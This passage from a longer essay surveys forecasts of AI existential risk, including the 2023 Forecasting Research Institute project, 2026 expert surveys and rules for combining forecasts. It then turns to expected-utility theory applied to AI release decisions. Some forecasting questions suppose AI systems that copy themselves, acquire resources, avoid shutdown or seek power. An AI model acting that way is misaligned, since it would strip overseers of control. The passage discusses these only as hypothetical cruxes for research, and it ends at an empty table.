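In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with a smaller group and more discussion. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about AI. Staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and other people in effective altruism had suggested the concerned experts. The participants read, exchanged messages and talked on video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

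The sceptics and the concerned group estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that kept either the population below one million or the world's yearly output below $1 trillion for at least a million years. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. The debate contributed little to even this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because politicians and the public were paying more attention to AI after the release of GPT-4.

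The two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason they still disagreed. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics left out the first point the concerned group made about its own position, which was that survival requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely. Cappelen and colleagues' list of ways to survive takes the same approach, which can make a high estimate of risk look like the natural result.

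Different expectations about the next few years didn't explain much of the disagreement either. The participants looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between them from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

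Rosenberg and colleagues connect the disagreement to broader outlooks. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that many large animals died out when humans, who were more intelligent, arrived. The concerned group also put more trust in arguments with several steps. One reader thinks such an argument is probably weak if it can't persuade people who have good forecasting records and little to lose by changing their minds. This view has some merit, but the sceptics' arguments didn't persuade the concerned group either, and the institute had deliberately chosen people who disagreed strongly.

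The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, to a wider set of bad outcomes that included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low well-being. The concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the sceptics expected this in 2450. The sceptics did not see their low numbers as a reason for complacency, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

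### The panel and surveys published in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs a regular panel of AI experts, with superforecasters and members of the public for comparison. Its report *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results of a survey held from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The institute described two possible futures. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The table shows the median expert's estimate of the probability that an AI catastrophe kills more than 10% of humanity within five years.

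| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Asking for separate estimates makes it easier to see what people disagree about. Two experts could both accept the last row of the table and still have different overall estimates if one thinks rapid progress is likely and the other doesn't. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, someone who gave rapid progress a 20% chance would put the overall risk by 2100 at 3.6%, and someone who gave it a 60% chance would put it at 6.8%.

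AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed a much larger group of AI researchers, without selecting them for an interest in forecasting. Portfolio reports the results of the December 2024 round, which AI Impacts published in September 2026. The researchers estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Their median estimate was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and their mean was 18.3%. Hanania, a commentator, notes that a quarter of the answers were at or below 1% and another quarter at or above 25%, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

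AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers, and about 10% replied. Of the 1,489 who answered some version of the question, 51% gave a probability of at least 10%. The share among everyone invited could range from about 5%, if nobody who ignored the invitation would have given so high an answer, to about 95%, if all of them would have. Neither extreme is plausible, but the answers alone can't rule them out. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader argues that people underrate its robustness because they misunderstand its methods. Researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential may be more likely to take part in such surveys, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because they now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts uses to find participants.

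AI models' answers to the survey's question have a similar median but vary far less. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports answers from 241 models from 33 developers, with a median of 10.0% and the middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%. This is weak support for the figure, because the models were trained on much of the same text, which probably included reports of earlier surveys. Their 241 answers may therefore not be much more informative than one.

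Other surveys use "catastrophe" for much smaller events. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts considered 24 kinds of risk and gave each of 18 a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if nothing changed. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The panel's threshold of 10% of humanity is about 800 million deaths, so comparing the two sets of figures directly would be misleading.

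### Combining 20% and 0.12%

An outsider who respects both sides of the 2023 project may want to combine their forecasts of 20% and 0.12% into a single number. The arithmetic mean is about 10%. The corresponding odds are 0.25 and about 0.0012, and their geometric mean (the square root of their product) is about 0.0173, which corresponds to a probability of about 1.7%.

The arithmetic mean is right if the outsider thinks one of the two groups has the correct probability and each is equally likely to be right. She is then averaging over her own uncertainty, as with the two theories of AI in the last section. The arithmetic mean also gives the same answer however people divide up the outcomes. Suppose the concerned group's 20% consists of 19% for an AI takeover and 1% for human misuse, and the sceptics' 0.12% consists of 0.01% and 0.11%. Averaging each part and adding the results gives 10.06%,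 the same as averaging the totals. The geometric mean of odds gives 0.48% and 0.33% for the parts, which add up to less than half of the 1.7% it gives for the totals.

When both groups agree on the likelihood ratio of new evidence, the geometric mean of odds has the advantage of giving the same result whether an outsider updates the forecasts before or after combining them. Suppose the ratio is 8, as for the flag in the release example. The concerned group moves to 67% and the sceptics to 0.95%. Combining these by the geometric mean of odds gives 12%, and so does combining the original forecasts first and then updating. The arithmetic mean gives 34% if the outsider updates first and 47% if she averages first, so she has to choose between the two figures.

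The geometric mean also makes sense if both forecasts are rough readings of the same evidence, each too high or too low by some random factor. If one forecaster multiplies the true odds by ten and another divides them by ten, the geometric mean of their odds equals the true odds. Its weakness, as with the two theories of AI, is that one extremely low figure can dominate the result.

Samotsvety (2022) reduced this problem by dropping the highest and lowest forecasts before taking the geometric mean of odds. The team estimated a 25% chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100, barring an earlier catastrophe. The median also limits the influence of extreme forecasts, and in the 2022 tournament median forecasts were about one standard deviation more accurate than individual ones. With only two forecasts, though, trimming leaves nothing to average, and the median equals the arithmetic mean.

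Any average can be wrong if the forecasters have separate evidence. Suppose both groups began with a 0.1% credence and then learned unrelated facts, which raised one group to 20% and the other to 0.12%. Someone who knew all the facts should multiply the prior odds by both likelihood ratios, which gives 23%, higher than either forecast. If both groups had begun at 50% and reached the same forecasts, this calculation would give 0.03%, lower than either. Neither case seems to describe the 2023 project well, since the participants had spent weeks sharing what they knew and mostly disagreed about how to interpret it.

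For this pair, the arithmetic mean therefore seems the better starting point for someone who has to act, because the disagreement looks more like a choice between two worldviews than like random error. She can weight the two views unequally. If she thinks there is only a 10% chance that the concerned group is right, the weighted mean is 2.1%, close to the geometric mean of odds. The choice of forecasters can matter as much as the rule for combining their forecasts. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* criticizes combined forecasts of existential risk because some differ more than tenfold, and it places more trust in its own estimates than in any of them.

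### Finding questions that will have answers sooner

A question about 2030 can improve a forecast for 2100 if its answer would change that forecast substantially. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, looked for such questions by interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters. Each gave a probability that AI would help cause human extinction before 2100, defined as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000, then named earlier events that would greatly change that probability. The team turned the answers into 75 precise questions. A conditional tree arranges such questions in a simple Bayesian network, whose branches show the probability of extinction if each event happens and if it doesn't.

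A useful question has a possible answer that would change the forecaster's credence a lot and isn't too unlikely. Rosenberg and colleagues give an example in which someone with a 25% credence in catastrophe considers an event with a 20% chance. If the event happens, her credence will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, her credence will rise to 29.7%. Her expected credence is still 25%, as conservation of expected evidence requires, so a measure of the question's usefulness must count the size of the possible shifts in either direction. McCaslin and colleagues express this measure as a percentage of what the forecaster would learn if an oracle told her whether the catastrophe will happen.

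Eight superforecasters rated 13 of the new questions and the 10 most popular AI questions from two forecasting websites. Nine of the new questions were more informative than any of the 10 popular ones. The best, about whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and society would respond ineffectively, scored 6.3%. Another, about whether AI systems would restrict people's lives on a large scale (for instance, by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year), scored 3.6%. A question about human-machine intelligence parity, the kind of milestone people often argue about, scored only 0.14%.

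The method assumes that people can predict how they would react to news. McCaslin and colleagues hope to check in 2030 whether forecasters revise their estimates as they said they would. The method also measures what would change forecasters' minds, which isn't necessarily what should. A forecaster who wrongly believes that takeovers always follow large accidents will find questions about accidents very informative. The sample was small, and the forecasters made many of the conditional estimates quickly. AI systems might reduce the work involved, since Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that they now match or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. But about a year earlier, when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions, they did significantly worse.

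### Smaller disasters as a test

We can also test forecasters on smaller disasters, which are more likely to happen than extinction. In the 2026 panel, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%. Using such forecasts to judge people's views on extinction assumes that small and large disasters have similar causes.

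This assumption may be wrong. Forecasters most often expected the smaller event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and neither requires an AI system to seek power. The superforecasters also thought the smaller event was more likely than the experts did, although in 2022 they had thought extinction from AI was much less likely than the experts did. If the smaller event happens, it will favour the superforecasters by a likelihood ratio of only 1.1, and it will provide little evidence about who is right about extinction.

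The Automatic AI Risks Outlook could help because its AI systems forecast disasters of increasing size, including intermediate ones. Harford reports that the systems forecast an 8.5% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050, and a less than 5% chance of one caused by AI. If their forecasts prove well calibrated for disasters that kill a thousand people, and later for larger ones, their forecasts for the largest will deserve somewhat more trust.

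The exact wording of a question can also decide whether an event counts. The panel gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models, so someone who had correctly foreseen that governments would soon intervene would have got no credit for it.

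### Rewards for predicting other people's forecasts

Organisers who can't wait until 2100 can reward forecasters immediately for predicting what other people will say. For example, they might ask a superforecaster to guess the AI experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction and pay her according to how close she gets. In the 2022 tournament, the people who were best at this gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source.

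The method assumes that people who understand others' opinions also understand the world better. That could be true, since both require paying attention to arguments one doesn't share. But if most participants give low estimates, and people tend to expect others to agree with them, those with low estimates will predict the group well even if they know no more about AI than the others. A forecaster who is right when nearly everyone else is wrong can still earn the reward by predicting their mistakes, so a high score doesn't show which opinion to trust.

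People can also easily confuse a prediction of opinions with a prediction of events. The expert panel once estimated what share of its members would say in 2030 that AI had followed the "rapid" scenario, and the average answer was 23%. According to a comment on Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first reported this as the probability of the scenario and corrected it after criticism in which titotal seems to have played an important part. The expected share can differ greatly from the probability. If everyone were certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" and the rest "slow", the probability that most of the panel would choose "rapid" would be zero.

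### Whether underestimating progress means underestimating risk

The superforecasters gave olympiad gold by 2025 only a 2.3% chance, but whether that error suggests their extinction estimate was also too low depends on why the extinction estimate was low. In the 2023 project, both groups already expected AI that exceeds humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental tasks by 2100. The sceptics gave it a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%. If we treat each group's medians as one person's credences, and assume that only such AI could cause the catastrophe, the sceptics gave it about a 0.13% chance of doing so if it arrived, and the concerned group about 23%. Becoming certain that powerful AI will arrive would therefore raise the sceptics' overall estimate only from 0.12% to 0.13%.

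The date of arrival could matter more. Suppose a sceptic expects powerful AI in 2090 and thinks it will then carry the same small risk every year. If it arrives in 2030 instead, there will be 70 years of risk before 2100 instead of ten, and her estimate should rise about sevenfold, from 0.12% to 0.84%. Similarly, the 2026 panel's median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 is five times as high if progress is rapid as if it is slow. So a person who underestimated progress has probably underestimated the risk this century too, unless she thinks timing makes no difference. But the concerned group's estimate was 167 times the sceptics', so a fivefold or sevenfold correction would leave most of that gap.

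To close the rest of the gap, the sceptics would have to change their minds about what powerful AI would do and how people would respond, and benchmark scores are poor evidence about either. Rosenberg and colleagues found that a demonstration of harmful behaviour, such as an AI system seeking power, would shift the sceptics' views. Fast progress can even lower someone's estimate of the risk if it alarms people enough to make them act. The three concerned participants who became less worried after GPT-4 had just seen AI improve considerably, but they gave more weight to the public's reaction.

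## Why choices should maximise expected utility

People who agree on the probability of a disaster can still disagree about what to do. In the release example, the company's safety officer accepts the 3% chance of a flaw but refuses to release the system, even though the expected loss is 3 units from releasing it and 5 from delaying. Defenders of expected utility think the officer is making a mistake. Some appeal to what happens in the long run, and others to rules that consistent preferences should obey.

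### The long-run argument

If a company faced the same choice with 1,000 separate systems, about 30 would have a flaw. The total loss would be about 3,000 units if it released them all and 5,000 if it delayed them all. By the law of large numbers, the average result of many independent gambles of the same kind is very likely to be close to the expected value of one of them. A company that always followed the officer's advice would therefore almost certainly do worse.

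The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises several objections. People make many important decisions only once or a few times. The results may also depend on one another, as they would if all 1,000 systems shared the same faulty code. And a good average is highly probable rather than certain.

Always maximising expected utility can make ruin almost certain. *Long-run arguments for maximizing expected utility* gives the example of a gambler who repeatedly bets on a fair coin. Heads triples her stake and tails loses it. If she values money in proportion to its amount, she maximises expected utility by betting everything every time. After ten tosses, her expected wealth is about 58 times what she started with. But she has a 1 in 1,024 chance of having 59,049 times her starting wealth, and otherwise she has nothing.

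Extinction is like losing the whole stake, because it ends all later choices. If each of 100 AI projects carried a 1% risk of extinction, humanity would have only about a 37% chance of surviving them all. A person can still use expected utility as a guide here by counting the loss of all later choices as part of what makes extinction bad. But a good long-run average is no reason to accept a gamble when a loss would end the series, so defenders of expected utility need an argument that applies to a single choice.

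### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern considered preferences among lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with known probabilities. They assumed four axioms.

| Axiom | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two lotteries, a person prefers one or is indifferent between them | She prefers a week in Rome to a week in Oslo, or the reverse, or finds them equally good |
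| Transitivity | If she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C | She prefers Rome to Oslo and Oslo to Hull, so she prefers Rome to Hull |
| Continuity | If she prefers A to B and B to C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B | Some chance of Rome, with Hull otherwise, is exactly as good as Oslo |
| Independence | Adding the same chance of C to both A and B doesn't change her preference between them | She prefers a raffle ticket for Rome to one for Oslo if both have the same chance of winning and the same consolation prize |

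Someone who would refuse any risk of death, however small, to get a second candy bar violates the continuity axiom, which also matters in disputes about tiny risks of enormous losses.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a utility function u for which she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

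The proof constructs the utilities by comparing outcomes with lotteries, as with the holidays in Bangkok, Cardiff and Amsterdam. Continuity guarantees that a suitable lottery always exists. In the release example, if no harm has utility 1 and the full harm has utility 0, delay has utility 0.95, because the company finds it exactly as bad as a 5% risk of the harm.

Now suppose the company tosses a fair coin to decide between delaying and releasing. By independence, we can replace the delay with a 5% risk of harm without making the lottery better or worse. Releasing carries a 3% risk, so the whole lottery is as good as a 4% risk and has a utility of 0.96, the average of 0.95 and 0.97. We can reduce every lottery in this way to a single chance of the best outcome, and a person who satisfies the axioms prefers the lottery with the highest chance.

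The theorem is compatible with caution about money. Someone can prefer a certain $1 million to an even chance of $3 million if the first million is worth more to her than the next two together.

### Savage's extension

Leonard Savage started with acts whose outcomes depend on the state of the world, without assuming known chances, and derived a person's credences from her preferences between bets. Suppose she can choose between a bet that pays $100 if an AI accident kills at least 50 people by 2030 and one that pays $100 if she draws a red ball from an urn where 30 of the 100 balls are red. If she prefers the bet on the accident, she thinks it more than 30% likely. Savage proved that if someone's preferences satisfy his axioms, exactly one set of probabilities fits them, together with a utility function that is again unique except for its zero and unit.

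Pawitan and Lee (2021) point out in *On rereading Savage* that anyone who accepts Savage's axioms must treat all uncertainty as ordinary probability. Donald Trump's re-election then has a probability in the same sense as heads on a fair coin. This would answer critics who deny that one-off events have probabilities, but they can reject an axiom instead.

Savage's counterpart to independence is the sure-thing principle. His example, reprinted in *The sure-thing principle* (2012), is a businessman considering buying property before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he should buy without waiting to find out. More formally, if two acts have the same outcome whenever an event E doesn't happen, a person's preference between them should depend only on their outcomes when E does happen. A company choosing between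 two repair tools that differ only in their effects on flawed systems can therefore ignore what happens if the system is sound.

The proof requires that, for every outcome, some act produces that outcome in every state of the world. Duncan Luce and Patrick Suppes objected that if one outcome is total bliss for everyone, some act would have to produce total bliss even after a meteor had wiped out humanity. Richard Jeffrey avoided such acts by asking which claims a person would prefer to learn are true, but his method doesn't determine a unique probability. Suppose a person has a 10% credence in a catastrophe and values the catastrophe at −9 and its absence at 1. A 5.5% credence and a value of about −17.2 for the catastrophe would fit the same preferences, so we couldn't tell from them whether she thinks a catastrophe is fairly likely or extremely bad.

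### The money pump for transitivity

The theorems matter only to people who have a reason to accept the axioms. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) tries to provide such a reason by showing that people who violate the axioms could end up paying for something they could have kept for free.

His opening example dates from 1955. A professor has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000 (A). He prefers A to an associate professorship at $5,500 (B), and B to an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C), because in each case the higher rank is more prestigious. But he prefers C to A, because the $1,000 difference in pay outweighs the prestige. He pays the dean $20 to exchange A for C, $20 to exchange C for B, and $20 to exchange B for A. He then has the same offer he started with and has lost $60.

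A professor who knew about all three offers could avoid this by stopping at C, because he would realise that accepting B would lead him to pay for A. Gustafsson and Wlodek Rabinowicz therefore devised a different series of offers. The dean first offers to end the negotiation and let him keep A if he pays $20. If he refuses, the dean will offer him B in exchange for A, and if he refuses that too, the dean will offer him C.

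The professor reasons backwards from the last offer, where he would take C instead of A. The second offer is therefore in effect a choice between B and C, and he would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between B and A minus $20. He prefers A minus $20, so he pays immediately, although he could have kept A without paying by refusing every offer.

Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, notes that the classic argument covers only cycles of strict preference. Someone who prefers A to B but is indifferent between B and C, and between C and A, also violates transitivity. Gustafsson covers this case by offering such a person gambles on three events, exactly one of which will happen.

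| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | A | B | C |
| Gamble 2 | B | C | A |
| Gamble 3 | C | A | B |

Gamble 1 has a better prize than Gamble 2 in one event and equally good prizes in the other two. Gamble 2 has the same advantage over Gamble 3, and Gamble 3 has it over Gamble 1. If she prefers a gamble that is better in one event and no worse in the others, her strict preferences form a cycle that the dean can exploit.

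This argument for transitivity is strong. The professor could escape by changing his preferences once he saw the danger, but then he would have given up his cyclic preferences, as Gustafsson thinks he should.

### The Allais choices

The economist Maurice Allais challenged independence with two choices, each between two gambles. We can describe them as lotteries with 100 tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
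|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| Gamble 3 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, because they don't want to risk losing a guaranteed million. They also prefer Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, because both will probably pay nothing and Gamble 4 has the larger prize.

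No utility function fits both preferences. If we give $0 a utility of 0, preferring Gamble 1 requires

u($1 million) > 0.10 × u($5 million) + 0.89 × u($1 million),

which simplifies to 0.11 × u($1 million) > 0.10 × u($5 million). Preferring Gamble 4 requires exactly the opposite. The last column of the table shows why. Tickets 12–100 pay the same in both gambles of each pair, so by the sure-thing principle they should make no difference, and without them the two choices are identical.

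Savage had the usual preferences at first, but when he arranged the prizes in a table like this one, he decided he had made a mistake and changed his mind about the second pair. Other people keep both preferences after seeing the table. Daniel Ellsberg's puzzle about urns with unknown contents poses a similar challenge.

People may have similar preferences about catastrophes. Someone might pay much more to reduce a risk of extinction from 1% to zero than from 90% to 89%. Expected utility theory values the two reductions equally if the outcomes have the same utilities in both cases and a given payment lowers utility by the same amount.

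### Buchak's risk-weighted theory

The philosopher Lara Buchak defends the Allais preferences. In her theory, a person starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds the possible improvement, weighted by a function r of its probability. For a gamble with a probability p of the better outcome, the value is

u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)].

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², improvements that are less than certain count for less, so the worst outcome has more influence. With this function, the value of releasing the system is

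−100 + 0.97² × 100 = −5.91.

Delay is worth −5, so the safety officer should delay. The officer agrees with the company that the harm is worth −100, but gives more weight to the worst case. An officer who used expected utility could also justify delay by valuing the harm at −200.

With more than two outcomes, each further improvement has weight r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. Suppose $0, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2. If r(p) = p², Gamble 1 is worth 1 and Gamble 2 is worth 0.9901, while Gamble 3 is worth 0.0121 and Gamble 4 is worth 0.02. These values match the usual Allais preferences.

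### Whether caution leads to poor sequences

Gustafsson also constructs money pumps for independence, and one of them works against someone with these risk weights. Suppose she holds Gamble 1. If she learned that her ticket was among the first 11, she would trade her $1 million for a 10/11 chance of $5 million, which would be worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65. But before the draw she doesn't want to make this trade later, because planning to make it would turn Gamble 1 into Gamble 2, so she will pay a small fee to rule it out. She ends up with $1 million minus the fee, although she could have had the full million by refusing both the fee and the trade.

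She might reply that she would plan to refuse the exchange and stick to the plan. Gustafsson objects that refusing would be irrational if, after considering everything she cares about, she then preferred to accept. If making the plan changed her preferences, she would have avoided the loss only by giving up her original preferences. Peter Hammond proved a related result in 1988. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he showed that people who don't maximise expected utility will either be inconsistent over time or fail to choose purely by consequences.

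The argument relies on the assumption that a person should consider only the options still open to her, not what she planned or gave up earlier. The money pump for transitivity relies on it too, but the professor's cycle looks odd even without that assumption, whereas the Allais preferences look reasonable to many people. Paying to keep a future temptation out of reach isn't obviously foolish either. Independence therefore has weaker support than transitivity.

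In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao argues that all but the most risk-averse people would prefer a policy of maximising expected value if they considered their decisions as a series. In the release example, someone with the officer's risk weights would delay each of 1,000 independent systems if she judged them separately, losing 5,000 units in total. If she judged them together, she would prefer to release them all, which she would value at about −3,300 because the total loss would almost certainly be close to 3,000. The argument is good for routine releases but much weaker for a risk of extinction, which later successes can't offset.

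### Futures that a person cannot rank

Suppose that in one future AI does all the work and everyone lives comfortably, but people no longer decide anything important. In another, governments ban advanced AI, so people stay in charge but keep dying of diseases that AI could have cured. A person may have no preference between these futures without being indifferent between them. If she were indifferent, she would prefer the comfortable future once it was slightly improved. If she still has no preference, she has what Gustafsson calls a preferential gap, and her preferences violate completeness.

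Completeness requires only that she be able to rank any two futures after comparing them, even if she hasn't already considered every possible pair. Gustafsson compares her to a calculator, which can add any two numbers without storing all the answers.

A simple money pump for completeness starts with a person who has the comfortable future. She has no preference between it and the ban, so she might swap it for the ban, then swap the ban for a slightly worse version of the comfortable future. That would leave her worse off than when she started. But she might also stop at the ban, and Gustafsson agrees that this version isn't convincing. His stronger version includes more offers and assumes that she will avoid any step that has no possible advantage and might leave her with a worse version of something she could have kept. She then pays at the first offer for something she could have kept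 for free.

She could avoid such losses by never accepting anything worse than an option she had already turned down. Gustafsson considers this a sunk-cost mistake, because the earlier option is no longer available. His objection seems weak here because, unlike the person who sticks to a plan in the Allais case, she never has to choose something she likes less than another available option.

The essay *there are no coherence theorems* argues that the theorems people usually cite don't show that violating the axioms leads to such losses. This is true of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which concerns only preferences that satisfy the axioms, and of Dutch book arguments, which concern credences and don't limit what a person may prefer. The case for completeness therefore depends on money pump arguments, which need extra assumptions.

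Someone with incomplete preferences can't represent them with a single utility function, but she may be able to use several and choose an act when it has the highest expected utility under all of them. Suppose extinction has a utility of 0 and the ban has a utility of 60, but she can't decide whether the comfortable future has a utility of 50 or 80. A policy that leads to the comfortable future with a 10% risk of extinction then has an expected utility of either 45 or 72, so she can't rank it against the ban. If the risk were 30%, its expected utility would be either 35 or 56, and she should prefer the ban even though she still can't decide how good the comfortable future is.

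### From the theorems to advice

Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived utilities from preferences, so their theorem doesn't determine what an undecided person should want, but she can use it to work from easy choices to harder ones. For instance, once the company knows what risk of harm is exactly as bad as a delay, it can work out what to do at any other risk. But its utilities will be only as good as the judgements it derived them from.

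*Savage Revisited* (Shafer, 1986) describes an expected utility analysis as an argument by analogy, which compares a decision to a gambler's decision in a game of chance. Shafer thinks the analogy is sometimes convincing, and that other arguments are sometimes better. The comparison is close for a company that has released many similar systems, but less close for a decision about advanced AI, where people may not know the possible outcomes or how much they would value them.

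The theorems also leave open whose utility should count. A company can satisfy every axiom while caring only about its profits. A government that wants to count everyone's interests can't simply add up people's utilities, because each person's scale has its own zero and unit. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, if utility only measures preference, we can't assume that a utility of 10 for Alice equals a utility of 10 for Bob. The government also needs a view about how to compare people's gains and losses.

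The axioms also do not determine how bad extinction is compared with other losses. Suppose two people agree that an AI project has a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people and will otherwise save 200 million lives by curing diseases. One of them counts only people who are alive now. Her expected loss is 80 million lives and her expected gain is 198 million, so she supports the project. The other thinks extinction is ten times as bad as the deaths alone, because it also prevents all future generations. His expected loss is equivalent to 800 million lives, so he opposes the project. If both maximise expected utility, they will both support the project if the risk is below about 0.25% and both oppose it if the risk is above about 2.4%. Between those figures, they will make opposite choices even though they agree on the probability and satisfy every axiom.

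## Making a release decision by expected utility

The two people would change sides about the AI project at extinction risks of 0.25% and 2.4%. These are break-even probabilities, at which two acts have equal expected utility. The company's choice between release and delay also has a break-even probability.

### The break-even probability

Let p be the company's credence that its system has a hidden flaw. Releasing the system has an expected loss of 100p, and delaying to repair it costs 5 units whatever happens. The two are equal when

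p = 5/100 = 5%.

If the chance of a flaw is 3%, the company should release. Colleagues who put the chance at 1% and 4% don't need to resolve their disagreement, because both estimates are below the 5% threshold.

This division assumes that the repair always works. If it missed one flaw in five, delaying would have an expected loss of 5 + 20p, and the break-even probability, above which delaying is better, would rise to 5/80, or 6.25%.

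### What the audit is worth

The company can also run the audit before it decides. There is a 12.1% chance of a flag, after which it would repair the system and lose 5 units. Otherwise it would release, and in 0.6% of all cases it would release a flawed system that the audit had missed. The expected loss is

0.121 × 5 + 0.006 × 100 = 1.2.

Without the audit, the company's best choice is to release, with an expected loss of 3 units. The audit therefore raises expected utility by about 1.8 units, and the company should be willing to accept a loss of up to that much to get it. This gain from learning something before choosing is called the value of information. A perfect test would leave an expected loss of 0.15 units, so no test for this flaw can be worth more than 2.85 units.

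Information has this kind of value only if some possible result would change the decision. The colleague who starts at 30% would still be at 8.7% after a clean audit, so she would repair the system either way, and the audit has no such value for her. Someone who starts below about 0.65% would release even after a flag. The audit is worth most, about 3.3 units, to a person whose credence is exactly 5%.

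### Which input decides the choice

The table shows the expected loss from each option when one input changes. The audit column leaves out the price of the audit.

| Change | Release | Repair | Audit first | Value of audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 5 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Credence in a flaw is 6% | 6 | 5 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| Harm is 200 units | 6 | 5 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| Delay costs 2 units | 3 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
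| Audit flags 30% of sound systems | 3 | 5 | 2.2 | 0.8 |

Without an audit, the choice changes if the credence or the harm rises by more than two-thirds, or if the cost of delay falls by more than 40%. Since the choice is about equally sensitive to each input, it usually depends most on the least certain one. A company may know the cost of a delay to within 20% but the risk from a new kind of system only to within a factor of ten.

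The audit makes the decision less sensitive to such guesses. After a flag, the credence is about 20%, and repair is still the better choice unless the harm is below about 25 units or the delay lowers utility by more than about 20 units.

### Waiting before an irreversible step

Suppose the audit is free but takes three months, and the company loses 1 unit of benefits by waiting that long. Releasing now has an expected loss of 3. Waiting and then following the audit has an expected loss of 1 + 1.2, or 2.2. The company should wait, even though it prefers releasing the system to repairing it on present evidence.

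Waiting has this advantage, often called option value, because the company expects to learn something and can't undo a release. If it could withdraw the system after a flag and before any harm occurred, it could release immediately and reduce its expected loss to 1.2. If it expected to learn nothing, it would just lose 1 unit by waiting.

Rivals can also make waiting worse. Suppose a competitor may take the company's place if it waits, releasing an unaudited system with the same 3% risk. Each percentage point in the chance of this happening adds 0.03 units to the expected loss from waiting, provided the company cares about harm regardless of who causes it. Once the chance exceeds about 27%, releasing early becomes the better choice. Two companies could each release early for this reason, although both would prefer that neither did.

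### Economic growth against the risk of extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, applied expected utility to the choice between faster economic growth and safety from extinction. In his simpler model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but brings a fixed risk of extinction for each year people use it. American policy values a year of life at around $250,000, or about six times a person's annual consumption. If v is this multiple, another year of AI is worthwhile as long as

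yearly risk × v ≤ 10%.

With v = 6, the break-even risk is about 1.7% a year. If the risk is 2%, people should stop at once. If it is 1%, they should continue until they are rich enough for v to reach 10. Jones says he made up both risks for illustration.

How long that takes depends on how quickly the value of extra wealth falls as people get richer. If utility rises with the logarithm of consumption, v reaches 10 only when consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years and brings a one in three chance of extinction. Economists often use functions that flatten out faster, such as u = 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption and equals 1 today. On this scale, a year of life is worth 6 today, and no amount of wealth can raise it above 7. Under this function, people should use the AI for only 4.5 years and accept a 4% risk of extinction.

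Jones's second model has a single risk of extinction when people adopt the technology. The break-even risk is

1 − (total utility without AI)/(total utility with AI, if it goes well).

He assumes that without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the largest risk worth taking under three utility functions.

| What AI achieves if it goes well | Nearly logarithmic | 7 − 1/c | Flattens out faster still |
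|---|---|---|---|
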